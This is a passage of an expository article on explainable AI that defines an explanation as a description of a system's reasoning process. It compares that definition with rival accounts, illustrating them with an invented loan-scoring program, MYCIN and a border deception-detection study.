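# Explanations of AI Reasoning as Descriptions of a Reasoning Process: Definitions and Differences from Other Forms of Transparency

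## What a system tells its user: output, internals and explanation

In artificial intelligence (AI), an explanation is, roughly, an account of how a system arrived at a result, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision, a recommended film or the movement of a robot arm. Programmers have built explanation facilities since the 1970s, when the first medical advice programs let physicians question the advice. The field is now called explainable AI, and its researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is. Nunes and Jannach (2017) reviewed 217 studies in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* and found no clear consensus on what makes a good explanation. One definition of an explanation, associated with Giboney, Brown and colleagues (2015) and their paper *User acceptance of knowledge-based system recommendations*, is a description of a reasoning process.

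A bare output is a result, such as a label, score, recommendation or action, given without any information about how the system reached it. The internals are everything that happens inside the system between input and output, such as applying rules, multiplying inputs by weights and computing intermediate values. The reasoning process is the series of steps by which the system actually gets from its input to its output. "Reasoning" here does not imply thought or consciousness, so adding up a score counts as reasoning.

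### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a small program to decide on loans. (The example is an invention, and far simpler than real credit scoring.) The program takes in three facts about an applicant: yearly income in thousands, debt ratio in percent, meaning the share of income that goes on repaying debts, and the number of late payments on file. It then computes

score = 30 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt ratio − 10 × late payments

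and approves the loan if the score is 25 or more. One applicant earns 40,000 a year, has a debt ratio of 30 percent and has made one late payment. Starting from 30 points, the program takes four steps.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add points for income | 30 + 0.5 × 40 | 50 |
| Subtract points for debt | 50 − 0.8 × 30 | 26 |
| Subtract points for late payments | 26 − 10 × 1 | 16 |
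| Compare with the pass mark | 16 is below 25 | Refused |

If the applicant's screen shows only "refused", the applicant has a bare output. Adding "16" would hardly help someone who knows neither the pass mark nor what went into the total. Suppose the lender sends a letter instead: "Every applicant starts with 30 points. Your income added 20, your debts took away 24, and one late payment took away 10. That left you with 16 points, and we lend at 25 or more."

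The letter helps the applicant respond to the decision in ways that the word "refused" alone would not. If the late payment belongs to somebody else with the same name, the applicant can dispute that specific entry, and without it the score would be 26, which is enough for the loan. An applicant who also knows the formula can work out that, with everything else unchanged, the loan would have been approved at a debt ratio of 18.75 percent or less, or at an income of 58,000 or more.

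### Process, record and description

The process, the record and the description in this example are easy to confuse. The process is the arithmetic, which the machine starts and finishes in a fraction of a second. A record is whatever the process leaves behind. If the programmer has added code that saves each intermediate value, a file will contain 50, 26, 16 and "fail". A record like this of the steps in one case is a reasoning trace. The letter is a description. Because its reader has never seen the formula, it explains the steps in ordinary words and leaves out file formats and variable names.

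Any of these can be missing while the rest of the system works. Many programs run without saving their intermediate values, and many logs are never turned into prose. A description can also exist without a record behind it. A clerk who knows roughly how the program works could write the applicant a plausible letter from memory, and might get it wrong. A fluent letter is therefore no evidence that anyone consulted a trace, and the letter may be inaccurate even when a complete trace exists.

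Engineers had built this separation into software by the end of the 1970s. MYCIN was a program that advised physicians on diagnosing and treating infections, and TEIRESIAS was a companion program that answered questions about MYCIN's behaviour. *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, describes its design. The designers first chose the smallest unit of behaviour they would explain, the use of a single rule. They then changed MYCIN's code to record each attempt to use a rule in a history. To make the history intelligible, they used the framework MYCIN already worked with, a tree in which each goal branches into the smaller goals that would settle it. Finally, they wrote separate code that read the history and interpreted it for the user in terms of the tree.

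For example, MYCIN asks the physician whether a culture contained a significant number of a certain organism, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies with the rule it is applying. The method of collection was sterile, so if the organism also appeared in significant numbers and the site is not normally sterile, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9 on MYCIN's scale) of disease that calls for treatment. Typing WHY again moves up the tree to the goal that conclusion serves, and typing HOW moves down it. The physician sees only a translation of the relevant part of the raw history.

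Most later designers also translated the system's trace for users instead of showing it directly. Nunes and Jannach reviewed 190 explanation techniques and tools, of which 109 used natural language. They counted 104 that conveyed the steps of the system's inference, but only 5 that presented users with a log or trace. When early systems showed users little more than a log of the rules applied, non-experts often could not follow it, and in many cases it ended up being useful only to programmers looking for faults.

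### Three kinds of system

How hard it is to describe a system's reasoning process depends heavily on how the system works. A knowledge-based system, also called an expert system, draws conclusions from stored expert knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies these rules to the case at hand. MYCIN had about 500 rules, according to *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026), and its developers wrote them by hand with the help of medical experts. The steps are easy to read off because each one applies a rule, and a rule about cultures and sterile sites needs little rewording for a physician to understand it. However, *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) points out that most expert systems also contain rules that do bookkeeping or make the program faster, and these appear in the trace alongside the rules that express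 expert knowledge.

A learned model gets its numbers from data. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs fit the known results of many past cases. Learning alone does not make a model hard to follow. If an analyst had fitted the 0.5, the 0.8 and the 10 in the lender's formula to thousands of old loans, the applicant's letter would read the same. The difficulty comes from size and from numbers that have no names. Both are typical of neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic units. ResNet, a widely used network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). A developer could make a complete printout of those operations, but reading it at one operation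 per second would take more than 300 years. The reader would also learn little from it because, as Molina notes, the weights do not correspond directly to the symbols people use, whereas each term in the lender's formula stands for something with a name, such as income or late payments. *Explanation* raised this problem in 1980 with the example of a program that calculates the values in an electrical network, where reciting the arithmetic would explain little of the reasoning and teach little physics.

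A language model is a neural network that developers have trained on very large amounts of writing to predict what comes next. It builds an answer by computing each new word or part of a word from the text so far. It is hard to read for all the reasons ResNet is, but it can also produce sentences about its own reasoning, which an image classifier cannot. Given the loan application, it might write that the debts are high for the income and that there is a late payment on file, and only then write "refuse". Intermediate text of this kind is called a chain of thought. The network generates it in the same way as the verdict, and no separate program compiles it from a record of the network's computation. Because it resembles the lender's letter, readers will naturally take it for a description of what went on inside, but Molina cautions that such text is not necessarily a faithful picture of the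 internal mechanisms. A reader therefore has the model's sentences without knowing how they relate to its steps, whereas a knowledge-based system has readable steps that someone has to put into sentences.

### Why the definition matters

Much of this would be a quarrel about words if nobody had to act on the word "explanation". Suppose a contract obliges the lender's developer to provide explanations. If that means descriptions of the reasoning process, the developer has to preserve the intermediate values for each applicant and write software that turns them into words. A leaflet on how lenders think about risk would not meet the requirement. The work also has to start early, at least on the evidence of TEIRESIAS, whose designers concluded that a facility like theirs could not be added to an existing system afterwards. (Methods that attach explanations to finished models have appeared since.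 They bring a problem of accuracy with them.)

What a user can conclude from an explanation also depends on whether it meets the definition. An applicant whose letter describes the process can work out that the application would have been approved without the late payment. If the lender had instead written that people with heavy debts often fail to repay, the statement might be true and the refusal sensible, but the applicant could not tell from it how the program reached 16 or what would have changed the answer.

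Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, sort what a study could examine into four groups: whether and how people use explanations, what they learn, how they perceive the system, and how well they judge. Giboney and colleagues studied how far acceptance depends on the fit between a system's explanations and the ones users already have in mind. These measurements are useful, but they are all measurements of users, who could accept an explanation with wrong arithmetic as easily as a correct one. If an explanation is by definition a description of the reasoning process, experimenters have to compare the text with that process before claiming to have tested explanations.

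### Four questions

Someone who accepts the definition still has to decide what the explanation describes. The lender's letter describes the steps in one case. It could have described the lender's general policy of weighing debts against income, or the reason a late payment deducts 10 points rather than 5. The program's run does not include the reason for the 10-point deduction.

Preece (2017) observes that explanations from an AI system need a form that people can communicate in, and lists mathematical, logical, linguistic and visual forms. The applicant could receive the formula, a rule, a paragraph or a bar chart. The level of detail matters as much as the form. For a chess program, *Explanation* rejects the account that it "picked the best choice", which reveals nothing about how it chose. It also rejects an account of data moving between the processor's registers, because that leaves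 out the chess.

Shortening an explanation can make it a less accurate description of the process. A lender who wanted a shorter letter could write "refused because of your debts". That is defensible, since with no debts the score would have been 40, but it leaves out that the late payment alone lowered the score from 26 to 16. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a central tension between concise and accurate explanations, and notes that when designers explain a complex system through a simpler model, the explanation inherently differs from the way the system operates.

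Finally, the right explanation depends on who receives it. The lender's programmer would rather have the trace than the letter. According to *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019), the earliest explanations were basic traces like this one, which considered no user except the system's designer, and later researchers called them "naïve explanations". The designers of TEIRESIAS, by contrast, chose to make their explanations comprehensible to people who knew medicine rather than people who knew programming. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) considers everyone who deals with a system or is affected by it, and predicts that each group will have its own view of how interpretable the system is. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats explanation as a conversation in which the recipient ultimately decides whether the account is sound or sufficient. On that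 view, the same letter, accurately describing the same process, could succeed as an explanation for one applicant and fail for another.

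## Explanation as a description of a reasoning process: Giboney et al.

Knowledge-based systems can improve people's decisions, yet people continue to resist their recommendations. Giboney and colleagues wanted to know how explanations affect whether people accept these recommendations. They published their paper in *Decision Support Systems* in April 2015, after presenting an earlier version at a conference in Hawaii in 2012. Their abstract doesn't define "explanations", and "a description of a reasoning process" is a paraphrase of their definition rather than a quotation, so its exact wording, such as the "a" before "reasoning process", can't support an argument.

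The idea is older than the paper. Southwick set it out in 1991 while separating two activities that people call explaining.

### Two senses of "explain"

One activity, which Southwick calls scientific explanation, is a way of solving problems. It relies on abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. In Southwick's example, a dog comes in soaking wet, and an explanation might be that it is raining outside. Southwick considers abduction risky because it goes from a small amount of data to a working hypothesis, and cites research on people who developed theories, often mistaken, about how computers operate.

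The other activity is giving an account of how a process or state comes about. For a system that reasons, this is an account of its reasoning, which Southwick calls a procedural or reasoning explanation. Southwick's review covers only explanations of this kind, whatever method of reasoning the system uses. Giboney and colleagues also define explanation in this sense.

Scientific explanations and reasoning explanations are easy to confuse in a diagnostic program, because the program's conclusion is itself an explanation. If MYCIN concludes that a certain organism is causing an infection, that conclusion explains the patient's symptoms in the scientific sense. A physician who asks how MYCIN reached the conclusion wants a reasoning explanation, which repeating the diagnosis doesn't provide. Similarly, if a program judges that a traveller is lying, that judgement may explain why her voice shook,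 but it doesn't explain how the program reached it.

### One derivation, read in two ways

Southwick illustrates the difference with a program that works by deduction. The program has one fact, P, and two rules, P → R and R → S, where the arrow means "if the first, then the second". From these it can derive S. Southwick leaves the letters abstract, but in the wet dog example P could be "it is raining", R "the garden is wet" and S "the dog is wet".

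| | Scientific explanation | Reasoning explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Someone has observed S | The program has concluded S |
| Question | What would account for S? | How did the program get to S? |
| Answer | P | The program had P, derived R from it, then derived S from R |
| The answer is wrong if | it did not rain, or the rain did not wet the dog | the program did not take those steps |

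In the scientific reading, someone sees that the dog is wet and reasons backwards. A wet garden would explain the wet dog, and rain would explain the wet garden, so rain (P) is a hypothesis that explains the wet dog (S). The observation does not prove the hypothesis. If there were also a rule that a bath makes the dog wet, a bath would explain S equally well, and the observer would need more evidence to choose between the two.

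In the reasoning reading, the program already holds P and concludes S. It derives R from P and P → R by modus ponens, the rule of logic that infers B from "A" and "if A, then B". It then derives S from R and R → S in the same way. The explanation, which Southwick calls a proof trace, lists P and the two rules as the grounds for S. Southwick adds that the inference method is fundamental to understanding an explanation, so a fuller version would also name modus ponens.

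Someone giving either explanation might say "the dog is wet because it is raining". The scientific explanation is about the dog and the weather, while the reasoning explanation is about the program. Southwick calls the reasoning explanation "metalevel" because producing it requires some reasoning about reasoning. Each can be wrong while the other is right. If the weather is dry and someone has entered P by mistake, the scientific explanation is false, but the reasoning explanation is still true because the program did start from P and use the two rules.

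An addition to Southwick's case shows that an explanation in the reasoning sense must describe steps the program actually took. If the program also has a second fact, Q, "the dog has had a bath", and a rule Q → S, it can prove S from either the rain or the bath. Suppose it uses the bath and stops there, and someone then explains its conclusion by the rain. Each step of that explanation is valid and the program holds all of its premises, but the description is false because the program never took those steps. Checking a reasoning explanation therefore requires knowing what the program did in that run, not just checking the logic.

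The proof from P to S also lists the right facts and rules in a different order from the one in which a program like MYCIN would consider them. MYCIN is a backward-chaining program, which means that it starts from a goal and looks for rules that would establish it. It would start with S, find R → S, and only then look for a way to establish R. Whether this difference makes the proof a poor description depends on whether the search counts as part of the reasoning process, which the definition doesn't specify.

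### The parts of the definition

A description of a reasoning process involves the process, the description, whoever or whatever gives the description and, by implication, a recipient. The definition restricts some of these more than others.

The definition is least specific about who gives the description. Southwick writes about systems that explain their own reasoning, but a programmer who reads the log and phones the applicant also describes the process. So does the clerk who writes the letter from memory, if the steps happen to be right.

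An explanation has to describe the process that produced the output in question, because a system can reach an expert's answer without reasoning as the expert does. In a chapter on MYCIN's explanation facility, Scott, Clancey and colleagues say that a rule-based adviser need not be a psychological model of human reasoning. They consider it important that the program and the expert use the same or similar knowledge to reach the same or similar answers. An account of how a good physician would have reached MYCIN's diagnosis describes a reasoning process, but that process is the physician's, so the account does not explain MYCIN's output.

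An invented example shows what counts as a description. Suppose a program at a border crossing measures the pitch of a traveller's voice and the length of her pauses, and flags her if both exceed set limits. An officer might read any of the following messages.

| Message to the officer | Does it describe the program's reasoning? |
|---|---|
| "Flagged." | No. This is a bare output. |
| "Flagged. The program is right in four cases out of five." | No. It describes the program's past results. |
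| "Flagged. People with something to hide are often nervous." | No. It is a claim about people, and the program did not use it as a step. |
| "Flagged. Her pitch and her pauses were both over the limit." | Yes. |
| "Flagged. She avoided eye contact." | It claims to, but the program does not measure eye contact. |

The definition clearly excludes the first three messages, even if everything in them is true and useful to the officer, and clearly includes the fourth. The fifth is harder to classify because people use the word "description" in two ways. A witness who gives the police the wrong hair colour has still described the thief, though badly. On that looser reading, the fifth message is a false explanation. On a stricter reading, a text that gets the process wrong does not describe it at all, so the message only looks like an explanation. The looser reading is more practical because it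 lets an officer call the message an explanation before anyone has checked it, but it also means that calling something an explanation does not guarantee that it is true.

The definition also doesn't specify how complete a description must be. The fourth message omits the limits, the measurements and the rule that both limits must be exceeded. An officer might need all three to challenge the flag, but none to decide whom to question next. There is also no obvious point at which a description becomes complete. In the logical example, "S because P" leaves out both rules, and adding them still leaves out modus ponens. Someone could then ask why P → R holds, and the program might not contain the answer.

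The definition only implies a recipient and does not specify whether the recipient must understand the description. Southwick treats understanding as a matter of quality. Southwick criticizes simple trace explanations for, among other things, giving every user the same answer, although a novice will not be satisfied with what satisfies the system's designer, but still classes them as explanations. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) instead requires an explanation to be understandable and acceptable to the person it addresses, and allows it to be independent of how the system reached its decision. Under that definition, a well-received message about eye contact could qualify if it represented the reason for the flag, even though the program's steps did not involve eye contact.

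### Explanations and arguments

The title of the 2015 paper mentions both arguments and explanations, but its abstract does not state how the two are related. In general usage, an argument gives someone reasons to accept a claim that is in doubt, while an explanation describes how something already accepted came about. *Combining explanation and argumentation in dialogue* considers how the two work together when arguments supply evidence for explanations. It warns that this makes them harder to tell apart, and that confusing them can lead someone to see a fallacy where there is none.

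For example, suppose someone indoors says that it must be raining because the dog is wet. When asked why the dog is wet, the same person answers that it is raining. The first statement is an argument that uses the wet dog as evidence of rain. The second is an explanation of something nobody doubted, that the dog is wet. If both were arguments, the reasoning would be circular, since each claim would rest on the other.

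The explanations that come with a system's recommendations often have to both describe how the system reached its result and give the user a reason to believe it. When the officer reads that pitch and pauses were over the limit, she learns how the program reached its result. She may also take the message as a reason to believe that the traveller is lying, but only if she accepts that a high voice and long pauses are signs of lying. If she does not, the message still correctly explains the flag but gives her little reason to act on it.

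People who build knowledge-based systems have long wanted explanations to persuade as well as inform. Southwick gives four reasons why these systems need explanations: to assure users that the reasoning is sound, to persuade them that an unexpected conclusion is appropriate, to train them, and to help designers find faults. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, count explaining its reasoning among the most important abilities an expert system needs to be widely accepted. An experiment on acceptance tests how well an explanation persuades, and so how well it works as an argument, even if its text describes a process.

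### The deception-detection experiment

Giboney and colleagues studied acceptance in deception detection, and their abstract gives border control as an example. According to the abstract, humans detect deception accurately only about half the time, which is no better than chance if half of the travellers are lying. Even a moderately accurate system could improve on an officer's unaided judgement, but only if the officer was willing to follow it.

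Giboney et al. examined how the fit between the system's explanations and users' "internal explanations", meaning those in the user's mind rather than inside the machine, affects acceptance. A border officer will usually have some idea of why a person seems honest or dishonest, perhaps before reading anything from the system. An explanation fits well if it matches the way the user already accounts for such cases.

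Giboney et al. compared two theories of fit. Cognitive fit theory grew out of research on how the form of information affects problem solving. For example, a table suits someone who needs one exact figure, while a graph suits someone looking for a trend. When the form matches the task, the reader does less mental work. The theory predicts that explanations with better cognitive fit will influence users more and that users will evaluate them faster.

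Person-environment fit is a concept from research on organisations that describes how well people match their surroundings. For example, an employee who prefers to work alone may react badly to a policy that enforces collaboration. In this study, the concept led to the opposite prediction about time, that people would spend longer evaluating an explanation that fitted them better. This may be because people pay more attention to material that suits them, but the abstract does not give a reason.

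Explanations with better cognitive fit influenced people more, as cognitive fit theory predicted, but people also took longer to evaluate them, as person-environment fit theory predicted. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size or the number of participants, so readers can't tell from it whether better fit would change many decisions at a real border or only a few.

The result for time is more surprising. If fitting explanations persuaded users simply because they were easy to process, users should have spent less time on them, not more. Users may have been comparing the explanation with their own ideas, reconsidering an earlier judgement, or just interested in the text. Evaluation time alone does not show which of these happened, so the result is weak evidence that users examined the fitting explanations more critically.

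### Fit and truth

Fit relates an explanation to the user's beliefs, whereas the definition relates it to the system's process. Suppose the officer at the imaginary border believes that liars avoid eye contact. The message about eye contact fits her belief better than the message about pitch and pauses, but only the second message describes the program correctly. If the experimental result carries over to this case, the false message will influence her more. That should worry anyone designing such a system, because people who are right only about half the time may well hold poor theories of which behaviors indicate lying.

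Other evidence suggests that an explanation can affect users even when it doesn't describe a real process. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which students relied more on a simulated aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers after reading why it might make mistakes.

Southwick warned of a related danger in 1991, that some explanations may make a user happy with a conclusion without conveying the information needed to refute it. Southwick judges an explanation by whether the user can act on the system's conclusion or refute it, which is a more demanding test than whether the explanation influences the user. If an officer knows that the program relied on pitch, she can ask whether the traveller has a cold. If the message is about eye contact instead, she may reject it because she remembers that the traveller looked straight at her, but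 she will still know nothing about the measurements that produced the flag.

Fit is still a reasonable aim. A system's developers can often describe the same process correctly in several ways. "Her voice was higher than the limit we set" and a reading in hertz may report the same step, but most officers will find the sentence closer to their own way of thinking. The experiment gives developers a reason to choose the sentence. But if the program relies on something that officers never consider, no accurate description will fit their existing ideas closely. The developers can then train the officers, accept that the explanation will have less influence, or build a program that reasons more as officers do, though it may be less accurate.

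The reported results therefore bear on how to fit an explanation to its recipient, and much less on whether it has to describe the actual process. A study of that requirement would need to vary truth and fit separately. Experimenters could keep the program and its recommendations the same and give different groups an explanation that was true and fitting, true but unfamiliar, false but fitting, or false and unfamiliar. They would then measure how often people followed correct recommendations, rejected incorrect ones, and agreed with the system overall. If true explanations led to better decisions at the same level of fit, there would be a practical reason to require explanations to describe the process. If they did not, the definition could still be a sound account of what an explanation is, but its defenders would need another reason for the requirement, such as that a traveller has a claim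 to be told why the program flagged her.

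## Other definitions of explanation for intelligent agents

Giboney and colleagues define an explanation as a description of a reasoning process. Most rival definitions focus on what an explanation does for the person who receives it, such as clearing up a misunderstanding or answering a question. The everyday meaning of "explain" is broad enough to cover all of these definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that people speak of explaining the meaning of a word, how to bake a pie, and why they made a decision, which usually means justifying it.

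The refused loan applicant is a good test case because nobody disputes that the program gave the application 16 points, below the pass mark of 25. The definitions differ on what the lender has to tell the applicant about this result.

### Clearing up a misunderstanding

*Explanations from Intelligent Systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviews research on explanations, mainly from knowledge-based systems. It defines an explanation as a declaration of the meaning of words, actions or motives "with a view to adjusting a misunderstanding or reconciling differences" (quoted in Rosenfeld and Richardson, *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*). The definition assumes that the explanation comes from whoever supplied the information, in this case the system, and that there is some confusion or disagreement to resolve. According to Rosenfeld and Richardson, the AI researcher Roger Schank similarly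 holds that explanations address anomalies, which are situations that don't fit a person's internal model of the world.

Suppose the applicant has a decent salary, can't remember ever paying late, and expected to be approved. The refusal is then an anomaly, and the letter's line about a late payment shows where the applicant's beliefs differ from the lender's file. The letter may not reconcile the two, since if the late payment belongs to someone else, the lender still has to correct the file.

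An applicant who expected the refusal and is just curious about the scoring has no misunderstanding to clear up. Read literally, the definition implies that the same letter explains nothing to this person, which is hard to accept. The definition is also narrower than Gregor and Benbasat's own account, in which explanations matter to users when they perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or need a specific piece of knowledge to take part in solving a problem. Only the first of these clearly involves a misunderstanding.

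In another respect, the definition is broader than the descriptive one. If the applicant takes "refused" to mean a permanent ban, the lender can write that the decision applies only to this loan. This clears up the misunderstanding without describing any of the program's reasoning. According to *Explanations of Information Systems* (Haynes, 2000), Gregor and Benbasat count such clarifications of terms as one of four types of explanatory content, along with the line of reasoning, the justification for it, and the system's control strategy.

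### Answering a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, rather than a proposition, an argument or a list of propositions. He compares an explanation to a son, who is a man but is a son because of his relation to somebody else. Similarly, the statement "one late payment took away 10 points" becomes an explanation when it answers somebody's why-question.

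A why-question in this theory has three parts. The topic is the fact the person asks about. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the person has in mind, including the topic itself. The relevance relation determines what sort of factor counts as an answer. Haynes gives van Fraassen's example of someone asking why a light is on. "Because I flipped the switch" and "because we are expecting company" are both explanations, and which one the person wants depends on why they asked. For the applicant, the topic is the refusal, and the contrast class contains refusal and approval. If the relevant factors are the ones that went into the score, the late payment is a possible answer. If they are the lender's purposes, the answer might be that the lender wants its money back.

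Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen has no adequate way of restricting the relevance relation. Without a restriction, even the applicant's birthday could count as explaining the refusal. For a computer program, an obvious restriction is to count a factor as relevant only if the program used it. An answer then has to report something about the reasoning process, which brings van Fraassen's theory close to the descriptive definition. The main remaining difference is that his theory requires a contrast.

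### Why refused rather than approved?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and brought this work to AI researchers. Miller also defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, but adds that the word covers the cognitive process of finding an event's causes and selecting some of them, and the social process of passing that knowledge to someone else.

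A major finding of the review is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unstated. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. That is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

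In the applicant's case, the fact is the refusal and the foil is an approval. Without the late payment, the score would have been 26 and the program would have approved the loan. "Because of the late payment" is therefore a correct answer to "Why was the loan refused rather than approved?", and it is much shorter than the full letter.

It isn't the only correct answer, though. With the late payment still on file, a low enough debt ratio or a high enough income would also have brought the score to 25. Miller reports Lipton's view that asking "why P rather than not-P?" means asking for all the causes of P, which is no easier to answer than a plain "why P?". Miller also finds that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and are used to selecting one or two. The program's run doesn't determine which cause the lender should select. The lender could choose the late payment because changing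 it is, on paper, the shortest route to approval, or the debts because the applicant can still reduce them.

A more specific foil narrows the answer. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber's classification of four kinds of question, any of which the applicant could ask. Suppose the applicant had the same income and debts last year but no late payment, and a neighbour who applied this year earns 36,000, has a debt ratio of 15 percent and has also paid late once. The neighbour scores 30 + 18 − 12 − 10 = 26.

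| Kind of question | The applicant's version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why did the program refuse me? | All the steps from 30 to 16, and the pass mark |
| Contrast between outcomes | Why did it refuse me rather than approve me? | The late payment, among other possible answers |
| Contrast between people | Why did it refuse me but approve my neighbour? | The applicant's higher debt ratio |
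| Contrast between times | Why did it refuse me now but approve me last year? | The late payment |

The late payment can't explain the difference between the applicant and the neighbour, because they both have one. Income can't explain it either, since the neighbour earns less and gets 2 fewer points for it. The neighbour's lower debts make up for that with 12 points. Even a complete description of the applicant's run doesn't contain this answer, because the lender has to compare two runs to get it.

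Some foils are outputs the program can't produce. If the applicant asks why the program refused the loan rather than offering a smaller one, the answer is that the program can only approve or refuse. Similarly, in a dialogue that Miller invents, a user asks a system for classifying arthropods why it didn't label a spider as an octopus, since an octopus also has eight legs. The system replies that its function is only to classify arthropods. Both answers are true and useful, but they describe the program's intended function rather than steps in its reasoning.

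Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation needs a contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber think some don't. They hold that people often ask plain questions, with no contrast, out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that a good answer traces an unbroken chain of causes. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, a discussion paper posted online in 2022, argues that the contrastive and plain readings of a why-question should be equivalent when properly understood. *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, however, suggests that even a question that states no contrast, such as "why did Adam eat the apple?", can be rephrased as a contrastive one.

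The applicant's letter supports Van Bouwel and Weber's view. It gives every step without mentioning an alternative case, and it would be odd to deny that it explains the refusal. Van Fraassen's theory also leaves out how-questions. "How did the program get to 16?" is a reasonable question, and the descriptive definition covers it. Contrasts seem more useful for deciding which parts of a process to describe than for deciding whether a description is an explanation.

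### Meeting a request

The philosopher Peter Achinstein treats an explanation as the product of an act of explaining. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* summarises his theory as one in which explanation is communication between people, meant to provide the knowledge that a recipient has requested from a particular sender. The request doesn't have to be a why-question, and the answer doesn't have to be complete if the recipient doesn't need it to be.

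An applicant who asks the lender "which late payment?" needs a date and the name of a creditor. Another might ask what would get the loan approved next time, and needs a target, such as a debt ratio of 18.75 percent. The letter describes the steps correctly but contains neither piece of information. On Achinstein's theory, it is a poor response to both applicants, while a single line containing the information an applicant asked for could be a good one.

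Rosenfeld and Richardson illustrate how little description this theory may require. Suppose a neural network compares two pictures and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, and most people can't understand how it arrived at the score. Showing users the two pictures lets them check the similarity themselves, and Rosenfeld and Richardson accept that this can serve as an explanation. Under the descriptive definition it can't, because the pictures are the network's input and don't show how the network compared them. If the network had given a high score only because both pictures carried the same photographer's watermark, a user looking at two similar faces would agree with the score without learning that the watermark caused it.

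Fitting an explanation to a request is also difficult for a machine. Haynes cites the psychologist Charles Antaki, who suggests that a system needs information about what users don't know, what they want to know and why, and what they will accept as an explanation. The software that writes the lender's letters is unlikely to have any of this information about a particular applicant. Haynes addresses the problem with hypertext that branches from general statements into detail, so that users can choose what is relevant to them. Gregor and Benbasat also favour hypertext links, or automatic explanations if they are not too intrusive, because users seem to ignore explanations that take too much effort to get.

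### Explanation as understanding

Rosenfeld and Richardson's own definition goes further and makes the user's understanding central. They define explainability as the human user's ability to understand the agent's logic, and write the explanation, E, as a formula:

E = I(L(R × F, T))

The symbols are easiest to follow with the lender's program, on the assumption that an analyst fitted its weights to old loans.

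| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Features, the fields in the input | Income, debt ratio, late payments |
| R | Records, the individual cases in the training data | One row for each past borrower |
| R × F | The whole training set, with a value for every feature in every record | The table of past borrowers' figures |
| T | Target, the labelled category or number to learn | Whether each borrower repaid |
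| L | The machine learning algorithm that predicts T | The scoring program |
| I | Interpretation, a function that returns a representation of L's logic | The software that writes the letter |
| E | Explanation | The letter, or the applicant's understanding of it |

L first learns from the past borrowers' figures and repayment records, and I then turns the logic of the result into something a person can follow. E is the output of I, which in this example is the letter.

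In the text around the formula, E has another meaning: the human-centred aim of understanding L, which each user creates from her own understanding of the interpretation. Rosenfeld and Richardson expect two users to get different values of E from the same value of I. The formula rules this out, because a function gives one output for each input and no symbol in the formula stands for the user. If the lender sends identical letters about identical applications to an accountant and to someone uncomfortable with percentages, the formula gives them the same E, although according to the text their explanations may differ.

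Adding a function U, which stands for what a particular user makes of the representation, would remove the conflict. The formula would become E = U(I(L(R × F, T))), which does not appear in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*. The output of I is then the letter, and E is what the applicant gets from reading it. The descriptive definition calls the letter the explanation, while Rosenfeld and Richardson's text uses that word for the result of reading it. Both sides accept that both things exist, so much of the disagreement is about which one to call an explanation.

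In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding". They describe it as a process that requires transparent insights into the system, background knowledge that lets the recipient interpret them, and reasoning that turns those insights into understanding. Either the explainer or the recipient can do the reasoning.

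Sokol and Flach use the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of questions. A drawing of a small tree can explain its predictions to people who know how to read the diagram and what the questions refer to. A drawing of a very large tree is just as accurate, but many people can't reason their way through it. An algorithm then has to do some of the reasoning for them, for instance by finding a similar case on a neighbouring branch that the tree classifies differently. Even readable trees can be misunderstood, and they cite work by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical expertise wrongly took the first question in a tree to be the most important one.

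Understanding also requires more than being able to repeat what one has read. Sokol and Flach compare repetition without understanding to a student who memorises a textbook, passes the exam and then can't solve a related problem. They suggest testing recipients by questioning them. For example, one could ask an applicant who has received the lender's formula whether a debt ratio of 20 percent would have been enough. An applicant who understands the formula will work out a score of 24 and answer no, while one who can only recite it will have to guess.

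The drawback is that nobody can tell from a text alone whether it is an explanation. The lender's letter would explain the refusal to one applicant but not to another, and a developer contracted to provide explanations couldn't know in advance whether a letter fulfilled the contract. Sokol and Flach partly avoid this by referring to understanding in a selected group of recipients. A lender could try the letter on a sample of applicants and decide how many must answer the test questions correctly.

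### What the agent relied on

Molina's definition is the closest of these to the descriptive one. Molina defines an explanation as an agent-generated description that lets the user understand what the agent relied on to produce its result. Like Giboney and colleagues, Molina treats the explanation as a description, but their definitions differ in three ways.

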